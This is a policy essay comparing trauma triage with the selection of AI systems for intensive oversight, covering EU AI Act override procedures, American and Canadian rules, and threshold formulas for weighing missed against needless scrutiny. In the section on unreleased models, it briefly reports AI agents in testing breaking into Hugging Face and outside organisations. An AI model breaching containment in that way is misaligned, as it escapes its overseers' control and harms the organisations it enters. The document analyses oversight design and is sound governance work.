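# Combining Mandatory Rules and Expert Judgment When Selecting AI Systems for Intensive Oversight

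## What triage is and how trauma care divides rules from judgment

Triage is the sorting of cases, quickly and on incomplete information, to decide which get a scarce higher level of attention. The word is used mostly in emergency medicine, where ambulance crews and hospital staff triage patients every day. People who oversee artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because there are more AI systems than any overseer can examine closely, and they have to choose among them before anyone knows which will turn out to be dangerous. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article on AI in American government, argues that not all systems warrant the same scrutiny and proposes a central office to review those with the greatest impact. It adds that the public bodies that might do this work would first need more technical capacity.

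A shortage of examiners may reduce coverage more than quality. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a simulation in which an auditor checked language models' decisions about who gets resources. When limited to one review per turn, the auditor reviewed 65.6% of cases instead of all of them, but caught bias in those cases about as often as before (85.7% against 81.6%, not a significant difference). Putting the riskiest cases first recovered most of the lost coverage. The simulation sorted individual decisions, not AI systems, and tired human examiners might well become less accurate as well as slower. Still, the result is a reason to pay attention to the order in which overloaded examiners review cases.

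### The two errors

A hypothetical overseer is responsible for 1,000 AI systems and uses a fixed rule to choose which get intensive scrutiny, a higher level of oversight such as outside testing, document demands or inspection. Some years later, once the facts are known, a panel works out which systems had needed it.

| | Needed intensive scrutiny | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule selected it | 30 | 96 | 126 |
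| Rule left it alone | 10 | 864 | 874 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that need the higher level: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Sensitivity is the share of cases needing the higher level that the rule picks out: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- Undertriage is the share of cases needing the higher level that do not get it: 10 of 40, or 25%. If everyone follows the rule, it equals 100% minus sensitivity.
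- Specificity is the share of cases not needing the higher level that the rule leaves alone: 864 of 960, or 90%.
- Overtriage is the share of cases not needing the higher level that get it anyway: 96 of 960, or 10%, which is 100% minus specificity.

Even with overtriage of only 10%, 96 of the 126 systems under scrutiny (76%) did not need it, because 10% of a very large group is a lot of systems. If prevalence were 40% and the rule were equally accurate, only 60 of 360 examinations (17%) would be unnecessary. Prevalence in trauma care is low. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, put it at 3.1% among patients whom four English ambulance services took to hospital with more than trivial injuries.

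The definitions above match those that *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues) gives for American ambulance services. Other papers use different denominators, which can produce very different rates. *Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria* (Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues, 2018) reports undertriage of 12% in Michigan, but as a share of all patients in its data, most of whom did not have major injuries. Calculated that way, the invented rule above would have undertriage of 1% instead of 25%.

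Measuring either error requires a reference standard, a later and fuller assessment of whether a case needed the higher level. Trauma researchers often use the Injury Severity Score, a single number calculated from a patient's injuries as coded on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A score above 15 conventionally counts as major trauma.

That score measures how badly someone was hurt, not exactly what care they needed. In the Michigan data, 62% of patients with gunshot wounds to the trunk or neck scored 15 or less, yet 67% of the whole gunshot group had an emergency intervention. Judged by the score alone, many of those patients did not need a surgeon to rush to them. Fuller and colleagues used a broader standard, agreed on by a panel of experts, that covers critical interventions, serious single injuries, combinations of injuries, and whether the patient could benefit from specialist care. A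 designer who changes the reference standard changes the undertriage figure even if every triage decision stays the same.

### Two decisions: which hospital, and which team

"Trauma triage" covers two separate decisions, which different people make in different places.

In field triage, an ambulance crew identifies the few seriously injured patients who should go to a specialized trauma center, sometimes driving past a nearer hospital. The United States has had a guideline for this since 1976. The case for it rests on evidence that the choice of hospital affects survival. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centers had 20% lower in-hospital mortality and 25% lower one-year mortality than those treated at ordinary hospitals. The evidence for older adults is mixed.

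Trauma team activation is the receiving hospital's decision whether to call its full trauma team. Calling the full team takes up surgeons' time. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), which sets the standards for American trauma centers, requires a trauma surgeon at the bedside within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival (30 minutes at smaller centers) in at least 80% of the highest-level activations. Hospitals can also respond with a partial team or a consultation. The common definition of undertriage ignores these intermediate responses, so a badly injured patient who got a partial team counts as undertriaged.

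American rules separate the choice of hospital from the decision to have a team waiting there, and Newgard and colleagues state that their guideline is not meant for in-hospital team responses. English ambulance services use one checklist both to choose the hospital and to decide whether to phone ahead to alert the team. Fuller and colleagues counted a crew's decision as positive only if the crew took the patient to a major trauma center and phoned ahead. A patient who reached the right hospital unannounced therefore counts as a miss, which makes English and American undertriage figures hard to compare.

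### Where the rules stop and judgment starts

Both decisions use two kinds of criteria. Any case that meets a mandatory criterion goes to the higher level. When a case meets a discretionary criterion, a person considers whether to send it there.

Three of the four English ambulance services that Fuller and colleagues studied (London, Yorkshire and West Midlands) use four-step checklists. Steps 1 and 2, which cover vital signs and specific injuries, are mandatory. Steps 3 and 4, which cover how the injury happened and special circumstances, are discretionary. The fourth service, South Western, does not group its criteria this way. On recorded data, making all four steps of the London tool mandatory would have raised sensitivity from 56% to 87% but cut specificity from 85% to 29%, which helps explain why the later steps are discretionary.

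The American field guideline had a similar stepwise layout until its 2021 revision, when ambulance staff told the expert panel that it was too complicated to use at the scene. It now has two boxes. The red, high-risk box lists criteria for injury patterns, mental status and vital signs, and patients who meet any of them should, if feasible, go to the highest-level trauma center in the region. The yellow, moderate-risk box covers the mechanism of injury and a category named "EMS Judgment" (EMS stands for emergency medical services).

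The panel sorted criteria into these boxes largely by how well each one predicts serious injury. Vital signs and injury patterns are highly specific but miss more than half of seriously injured patients, so the guideline also needs weaker signs. Falls from a low height, for example, can kill older people, but they are so common that sending every such patient to a trauma center would overwhelm it. The panel put these falls under judgment, and only when they involve a significant blow to the head. It also put use of blood thinners there. The judgment category is a list of things for the crew to consider, and the panel noted that its value depends on the crew's training and experience.

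For the full trauma team, the American College of Surgeons requires every center to include eight criteria:

1. Low blood pressure at any time (below 90 mm Hg in adults, with age-specific limits for children).
2. A gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen.
3. A score under 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that runs from 3 to 15, where trauma is the cause.
4. Transfer from another hospital with a continuing need for blood.
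5. Direct arrival from the scene with a breathing tube already in place.
6. Trouble breathing, or an urgent need for an airway.
7. Transfer from another hospital with continuing breathing trouble.
8. The emergency physician's discretion.

Older studies refer to six criteria because the previous edition combined most of the breathing problems into one item. That edition also counted gunshot wounds to the upper arm and thigh, and it too listed the physician's discretion last. The American College of Surgeons published a new edition of *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

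The eighth minimum criterion, unlike the other seven, is not a fact about the patient. To comply with the standard, a hospital must give someone the power to call the team for a patient who meets none of the other seven. Such a call is an upward override, which is an expert's decision to send a case to the higher level although it meets no mandatory criterion. Unlike the English steps 3 and 4, the eighth criterion comes with no list of prompts.

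The opposite power, a downward override, would let an expert withhold the higher level even when a patient meets a mandatory criterion. The College's list doesn't include one, but staff withhold the higher level anyway or fail to notice that a patient qualifies. In Michigan, only 66% of patients who met at least one measurable criterion got the full team. So although the written rules allow judgment only to add cases to those the mandatory criteria cover, in practice judgment or inattention also removes some.

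### The same parts in AI oversight

The table below matches the parts of trauma triage to AI. The right-hand column is an analogy and nobody has tested it.

| Part | Trauma care | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The case | An injured patient | A model, an application built on it, or one deployment |
| Who sorts | Ambulance crew, emergency physician | Regulator, outside reviewer, or the developer |
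| What the sorter knows | Vital signs, visible injuries, how it happened | Development methods, scale of release, early test results |
| The higher level | Trauma center, full trauma team | Outside testing, document demands, inspection |
| Reference standard | Injuries and treatment in hospital records | None in settled use |

The first row is harder than it looks because a patient is one person, while one model can underlie thousands of applications and may be harmless in one and dangerous in another. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that risk depends on both the model and the context in which people develop and deploy it, including who has access and what other software it connects to. An overseer who sorts only models will miss dangers that come from deployment, but sorting every deployment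 would make the queue far longer.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting from what the sorter can know early on, namely the training data, the development techniques, and the nature and scale of deployment, such as whether the model is openly available and how many people it could reach. These look more like the mechanism of injury than like vital signs. Like a fall from a roof, they indicate that something could go wrong but don't show that it has.

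Who does the sorting matters more in AI than in medicine. An ambulance crew has little to gain by playing down a patient's injuries, but a developer that sorts its own systems may gain a good deal by keeping one out of the higher level. The developer also holds most of the information an outside sorter would need. Evidence about how well ambulance crews use discretion therefore does not apply to developers, and it can be applied to regulators only with caution.

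The higher level of oversight can vary a lot in size. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes third-party audits that test and monitor AI systems, verify claims about them and check whether they comply with regulation. How much an auditor can find out depends on data, computing power and access to the model. More data and computing power may make an audit possible even when a company resists giving access. "Send it for an audit" is therefore a much vaguer instruction than "call the trauma team". A designer would have to specify what oversight a selected system gets before measuring undertriage.

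### Existing work on triage for AI

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and one wider web search, all in late 2026, found no published work that applies trauma or emergency triage research to choosing which AI systems to scrutinize, and no test of such a scheme. Any lesson a designer takes from trauma care is therefore an inference. The AI literature does use the word "triage", but usually for something else. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), for example, is about AI models that decide which patients need emergency care.

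*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) comes closer in structure. It sorts the failures of AI agents into four levels of severity, adapted from an American military safety standard. Failures at the top two levels must be escalated to a human, those at the third are sampled periodically, and software handles those at the fourth automatically. This combines a mandatory rule with spot checks. But it applies to failures inside a system that someone is already monitoring, so the hard choice of which systems to monitor has already been made.

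Mougan and colleagues propose a sequence for testing a model. Evaluators begin with low-effort, unintrusive tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. In their worked example, about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the easier test gives the model strong hints. A model that fails even with the hints is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success proves little, so it calls for a more realistic test. The sequence is sensible, and like triage it uses a quick assessment to decide when a slower one is needed. It is still a proposal with an illustration, and Mougan and colleagues leave open how much information a test must provide to justify a given burden.

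*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest work, and it sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One works just like a mandatory criterion in trauma care. An incident escalates, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm, if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone extracts a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if the developer loses control. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report. None of the eight criteria corresponds to the emergency physician's discretion.

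They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five were escalated, two produced a lower-level alert and three were dropped, including an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for harms that build up from many small cases, and caught mass-produced sexual deepfakes only because one criterion lets assessors judge related incidents as a group. This kind of exercise is useful for finding gaps in a rule, but it can't give an undertriage rate, because the people who ran it also chose the incidents. Measuring that rate would require reviewing a fair sample of everything the criteria had discarded.

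## How current AI rules sort systems for scrutiny

Several governments use fixed criteria to decide which AI systems get closer attention, and most let someone override the result. The European Union has the most elaborate scheme. Its AI Act has one procedure for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and another for AI systems built for a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants.

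### General-purpose models in the European Union

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* places a general-purpose model in a higher class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model also belongs to this class if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes with the most capable models and could do serious damage across the Union.

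Measuring capabilities takes time, so the article also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The Commission can change this threshold. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, but a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

Once a model is in the class, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must also test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Examination by an outsider doesn't follow automatically. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission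 chooses when to use that power. In trauma care terms, using the compute figure to classify a model is roughly like choosing the hospital, and the Commission's decision to act is like the separate decision to call the trauma team.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so a notice can arrive before the model exists. If a provider does not give notice and the Commission learns of the model another way, it may still designate the model.

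This leaves the provider to do its own counting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organizations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

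A provider whose model meets the condition can request a downward override by arguing in its notification that the model should stay out of the class. The provider must show with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. On that wording, showing that the compute figure overstates what the model can do isn't enough. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model goes into the class, so doubtful cases receive scrutiny. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

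**Designation by the Commission.** The Commission can also add a model to the class even if its provider never crossed the compute line. It can use this upward override on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with three criteria that describe how a company built the model: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The remaining criteria cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results and degree of autonomy, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to meet the reach criterion.

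The annex assigns no weights to these criteria and gives no cut-offs apart from the presumption about reach. Much like the judgment category in the American field triage guideline, it lists things to consider. The criteria on reach and autonomy are probably the most useful, because a modest model that thousands of firms rely on would never cross a compute threshold.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 provides for reassessment of models that the Commission designated, but not of models that fell under the compute presumption and whose providers tried and failed to rebut it.

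**The scientific panel's alert.** Article 90 of the *EU AI Act* lets a panel of independent scientists send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. That is a low bar for evidence, but the procedural bar is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60. Asking the Commission to demand information from a provider requires the support of only a third of the members.

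Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to process it and either begin using its powers or close the alert. The office can reopen the question of whether the alert is complete by asking for more information. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

An emergency physician can call the full trauma team within minutes without anyone's permission, whereas the panel can only recommend. A slower procedure is easier to defend for a model than for a bleeding patient, and a majority vote protects providers against one scientist's pet concern. But a well-founded worry held by the four or five members who know a particular risk best cannot lead to a recommendation until they have persuaded more than two dozen colleagues.

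### What has happened so far

The panel's early history shows the risk of writing an override into law before anyone can use it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to oversee general-purpose models from August 2025 until the Commission's own full powers took effect in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until June 2026 (community.era.gv.at, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026), so for about ten of those twelve months there was no panel to issue alerts.

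Since then the panel has worked mostly as an adviser. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes members contributing questions to the AI Office's information requests and planning work on cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alerts, designations or successful rebuttals.

That silence is fairly good evidence about alerts, since the notice is about the panel's own activities, but poor evidence about rebuttals. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected. If the Commission had accepted a provider's rebuttal, the model would be missing from the list, and an outsider could not tell it from a model that never met the condition. Nobody outside the Commission can therefore calculate how often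 downward overrides happen or how often they are mistaken.

### The dispute over unreleased models

All these provisions apply only if the law covers the model, and whether it covers unreleased models is disputed. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 prompted the dispute. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, a research model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

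The case for leaving such models out rests on the law's text. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces Article 2, which applies the law to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. Article 2 also separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers conclude the law does not cover testing.

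Andrš takes the other side and warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope. Several passages of the Act can support that view:

- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model in purely internal processes, so long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The implication is that other internal uses may count.
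- Article 55 requires providers of models in the higher class to deal with systemic risks that stem from development, as well as from sale and use.
- The duty to notify can begin before a company has finished training a model, let alone released it.
- The exclusion for testing does not extend to testing "in real world conditions".

The real-world testing provision is probably the weakest argument for coverage, even for a model that broke into a real company, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and these break-ins were accidents. Article 55 and the notification duty don't settle much either, because they apply only to models that meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model and fall outside its exception. Recital 97 offers stronger support. If a company uses an unreleased model every day to write the software it sells, that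 use is hard to describe as a purely internal process with no bearing on its products. However, a recital guides interpretation and cannot override an article. The argument for coverage is therefore better for models in routine internal use than for models that have only been used in tests.

The Commission's inquiries may force an answer on whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. Stanciuc reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI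 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), that formal investigations could open that month.

The outcome matters more to triage than any detail of the override provisions. If the narrow reading prevails, the Commission could not designate an unreleased model, because it can designate only what the Act defines as a general-purpose model. The panel could not raise an alert about an unreleased model for the same reason. Such a model would also be missing from any calculation of undertriage because it would never have been among the cases to sort, much as an injured person for whom nobody calls an ambulance is missing from ambulance statistics.

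### High-risk systems in the European Union

Among AI systems with a particular use, the EU's AI Act applies closer scrutiny mainly to those whose use is listed in its Annex III. The list covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. The Act also applies closer scrutiny to AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices.

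Annex III sweeps in a good deal of harmless software, and Article 6(3) lets providers take some of it out again. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured records.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
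4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, whereas for general-purpose models the provider argues its case and the Commission decides. The provider must write down its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and enter the system in an EU database, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A national authority may review the reasoning later. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the provider got it wrong, it must evaluate the system, and it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape those requirements.

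A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work or their reliability. A program that converts CVs to a common format could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not. The rule replaces the provider's judgment, where lawmakers trust it least, with a condition that an inspector can check. How well this works depends on how clearly people can tell profiling from tidying up data, and some products will do both.

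If Annex III omits a dangerous use, correcting the omission takes longer. The Commission can add the use to the list unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects. In the meantime, a national authority can investigate a particular system that presents a risk, but it can't classify that system as high-risk itself.

The EU changed parts of these rules in July 2026 with Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register systems that providers judge exempt. The final text keeps the requirement, describing registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but asks for less information. Keeping it helps oversight because it preserves the list of exempted systems, which anyone would need to find out how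 many dangerous ones were wrongly exempted. Shorter entries make it harder to identify suspicious cases from the register alone, though authorities can still ask for the full written assessment.

The Omnibus also narrows the second route. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software for convenience, efficiency or performance does not count, even when it runs inside a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council made this change because they thought the old definition risked extending the high-risk label too far, which would be overtriage. The drawback is that the trigger now depends partly on how the provider describes its product.

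Nobody yet knows how often providers will use the exemption, because the duties it would spare them have not begun. Those duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Uuk, the related duty of some organizations to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights starts on the same date. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until May.

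### American and Canadian rules

American federal agencies sort the AI they use themselves. A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 of April 2025, calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact. An agency can judge that a listed use does not meet the definition, and it should also judge whether unlisted uses do.

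The requirements for high-impact systems include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. To do so, the officer must assess the system's risks in context and find in writing that complying would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The second ground can let a dangerous system avoid a safeguard because the agency badly needs the system. EU law does not let a model's provider avoid requirements on that ground. The officer also works for the agency that wants to use the system, but must track waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget, so there is a record of how many are granted.

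California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves almost no room for judgment about whom it covers. A "frontier model" is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. No official can exempt a developer that meets the criteria or add one that doesn't. The state's Department of Technology is to recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but any change would apply to every developer.

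California's rules are clearer than the EU's on unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. This requirement can apply even when a developer has released nothing new.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, ended up close to California's law. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and meeting their criteria does not by itself trigger an inspection.

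Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the level of scrutiny entirely on a numerical score. A federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a planned system, before using the system. The answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, which places the system at one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Requirements increase with the level, and from Level II up they include review by outside experts.

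The form itself can lower a system's risk score. A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, and if the department earns at least 80% of the available points, the risk score is reduced by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would drop from Level III to Level II. This rule treats every department alike, which an official's discretion would not. But departments report their own precautions, and the reduction can reduce the scrutiny that would show whether those precautions work. The process also still involves judgment, because people have to choose the answers.

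### A developer's precaution

Developers also sort their own models, and one well-known case was an override toward stricter treatment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters aimed at weapons questions and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

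Anthropic needed only doubt to move a model into a stricter category, whereas a provider in the EU needs substantiated arguments to move one out. Both rules favor more scrutiny when the evidence is uncertain, but Anthropic was judging itself under a policy it could rewrite and has since revised. One publicized cautious step is also weak evidence of what a developer would do if caution meant losing a launch.

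Most of the AI rules that allow judgment on individual cases let someone exempt systems from scrutiny, whereas judgment under the American trauma team criteria can only add patients. In the European high-risk scheme, the company under scrutiny makes that exemption decision itself. The Commission's power of designation is the clearest legal counterpart to the physician's discretion to add patients.

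| Scheme | Fixed trigger | Who may depart from it | Direction | Showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose models, above the compute line | Training compute over 10²⁵ operations | Commission, at the provider's request | Down | Substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risks |
| EU general-purpose models, below the compute line | None met | Commission, alone or after a panel alert | Up | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the higher class, under Annex XIII |
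| EU high-risk systems | Use listed in Annex III | Provider | Down, but never for profiling | Written self-assessment: no significant risk, and one of four conditions met |
| EU high-risk systems, after a provider's exemption | None; the provider has exempted the system | National authority | Back up | Sufficient reason to suspect misclassification, then an evaluation |
| US federal agencies | Purpose on the presumed high-impact list | The agency; its chief AI officer for waivers | Down; up for unlisted uses that meet the definition | For waivers, a written finding of greater overall risk or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations |
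| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Compute over 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Nobody | None | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Questionnaire score | Nobody; the form adjusts the score | Down | At least 80% of the points for reducing risk |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Model reaches a capability threshold | The company | Up | Inability to rule out that the model has reached it |

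## Weighing missed systems against needless scrutiny

Loosening a rule to catch more dangerous systems usually catches more harmless ones too. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how many needless examinations to accept for each additional dangerous system it catches. Doctors have had a formula for this kind of decision for decades.

### The threshold formula

Call p the probability that a particular system needs intensive scrutiny. If it does, scrutinizing it brings a net benefit B, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of the work. If it doesn't, scrutiny wastes C, which includes the examiners' time, the developer's expense and any delay for users. On average, then, scrutiny gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, and it is worth doing when pB > (1 − p)C. Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, or

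p > C / (C + B)

The formula comes from Pauker and Kassirer, two physicians who wanted to know when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their version as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. It is the same formula with H in place of C.

The table below applies it to the invented overseer of 1,000 AI systems. That overseer's rule selected 126 systems, of which 30 (24%) needed scrutiny. Of the 874 systems it did not select, 10 (1.1%) needed scrutiny.

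| Net benefit B | Threshold | The 126 selected (24% need it) | The 874 left alone (1.1% need it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times C | 16.7% | Scrutinize | Leave alone |
| 20 times C | 4.8% | Scrutinize | Leave alone |
| 1,000 times C | 0.1% | Scrutinize | Scrutinize |

The rule suits an overseer who values B at 5 or 20 times C. Once B exceeds about 86 times C, the overseer should examine everything, so at 1,000 times C the rule is far too strict.

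People who agree about the probabilities can still set different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Suppose B is 20 times C for the public, but a developer minds the cost of scrutiny five times as much. For the developer, C rises from 1 to 5, B falls from 20 to 16 because it is net of that cost, and the threshold rises from under 5% to 24%. Even with perfectly accurate probabilities, a developer that sorted its own systems would exempt many that the public would want examined.

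B is also easy to get wrong. It measures the harm that scrutiny would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the system could do. The formula also only works if p and B are independent. In an example from Djulbegovic and colleagues, a doctor keeps a patient on blood thinners after a first clot to prevent a second. But a second clot is also what defines the disease coming back, so the same event counts toward both p and B. They solve this by assuming the underlying condition is present and setting the threshold on the risk of the bad outcome. The doctor should treat if that risk is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of the risk that treatment removes.

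An overseer who defines "needs scrutiny" as "will cause serious harm" risks the same double counting, and the same solution should work. If an examination costs €1 million and removes half of the expected harm, it is worth doing once the expected harm passes €2 million. If it removes only a tenth, the threshold is €10 million.

All of this assumes the decision can't wait for more information. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a quick test is available. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests first. Suppose an AI overseer has a screening test that costs a tenth of C and gives the right answer 90% of the time, for dangerous and harmless systems alike. If B is 20 times C, screening beats doing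 nothing once p passes about 1%, and going straight to full scrutiny is better only above about 28%, so even this fairly mediocre test is worth using over a wide range of p.

### How trauma care set its balance

American trauma systems aim for undertriage of at most 5% and overtriage of at most 35%. They prioritize reducing undertriage because studies link it to more deaths, among children as well as adults, while they regard overtriage mainly as a waste of resources. But Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. Ambulance services therefore meet the overtriage target but miss the undertriage target, often by a wide margin. Undertriage runs as high as 51% among children, and about half of seriously injured older Americans end up in hospitals that are not trauma centers.

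This is partly because no rule in use seems able to meet both targets. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* cites a test of the American field criteria on 53,487 patients that found sensitivity of 66.2% and specificity of 87.8%, or undertriage of 34% and overtriage of 12%. Loosening the criteria would reduce undertriage but quickly increase overtriage.

Economists have studied how far it is worth going by measuring benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and calculating what each extra QALY costs. This puts B and C into the same units. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, simulated an English trauma system using nine triage tools that earlier researchers had fitted to American data. The table gives results per 100,000 patients for six of the tools.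 It omits the other three because another tool, or a mix of two, did as well for less money. The counts of patients reaching a trauma center include those whom a local hospital transferred later.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Seriously injured patients reaching a trauma center | Other patients reaching one | Cost per extra QALY, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | 88.6% | 4,607 | 13,841 | Baseline |
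| 57.0% | 80.0% | 6,331 | 21,339 | £25,039 |
| 64.2% | 76.1% | 6,763 | 24,741 | £27,311 |
| 87.5% | 62.8% | 8,165 | 36,334 | £27,624 |
| 90.4% | 58.4% | 8,339 | 40,177 | £35,791 |
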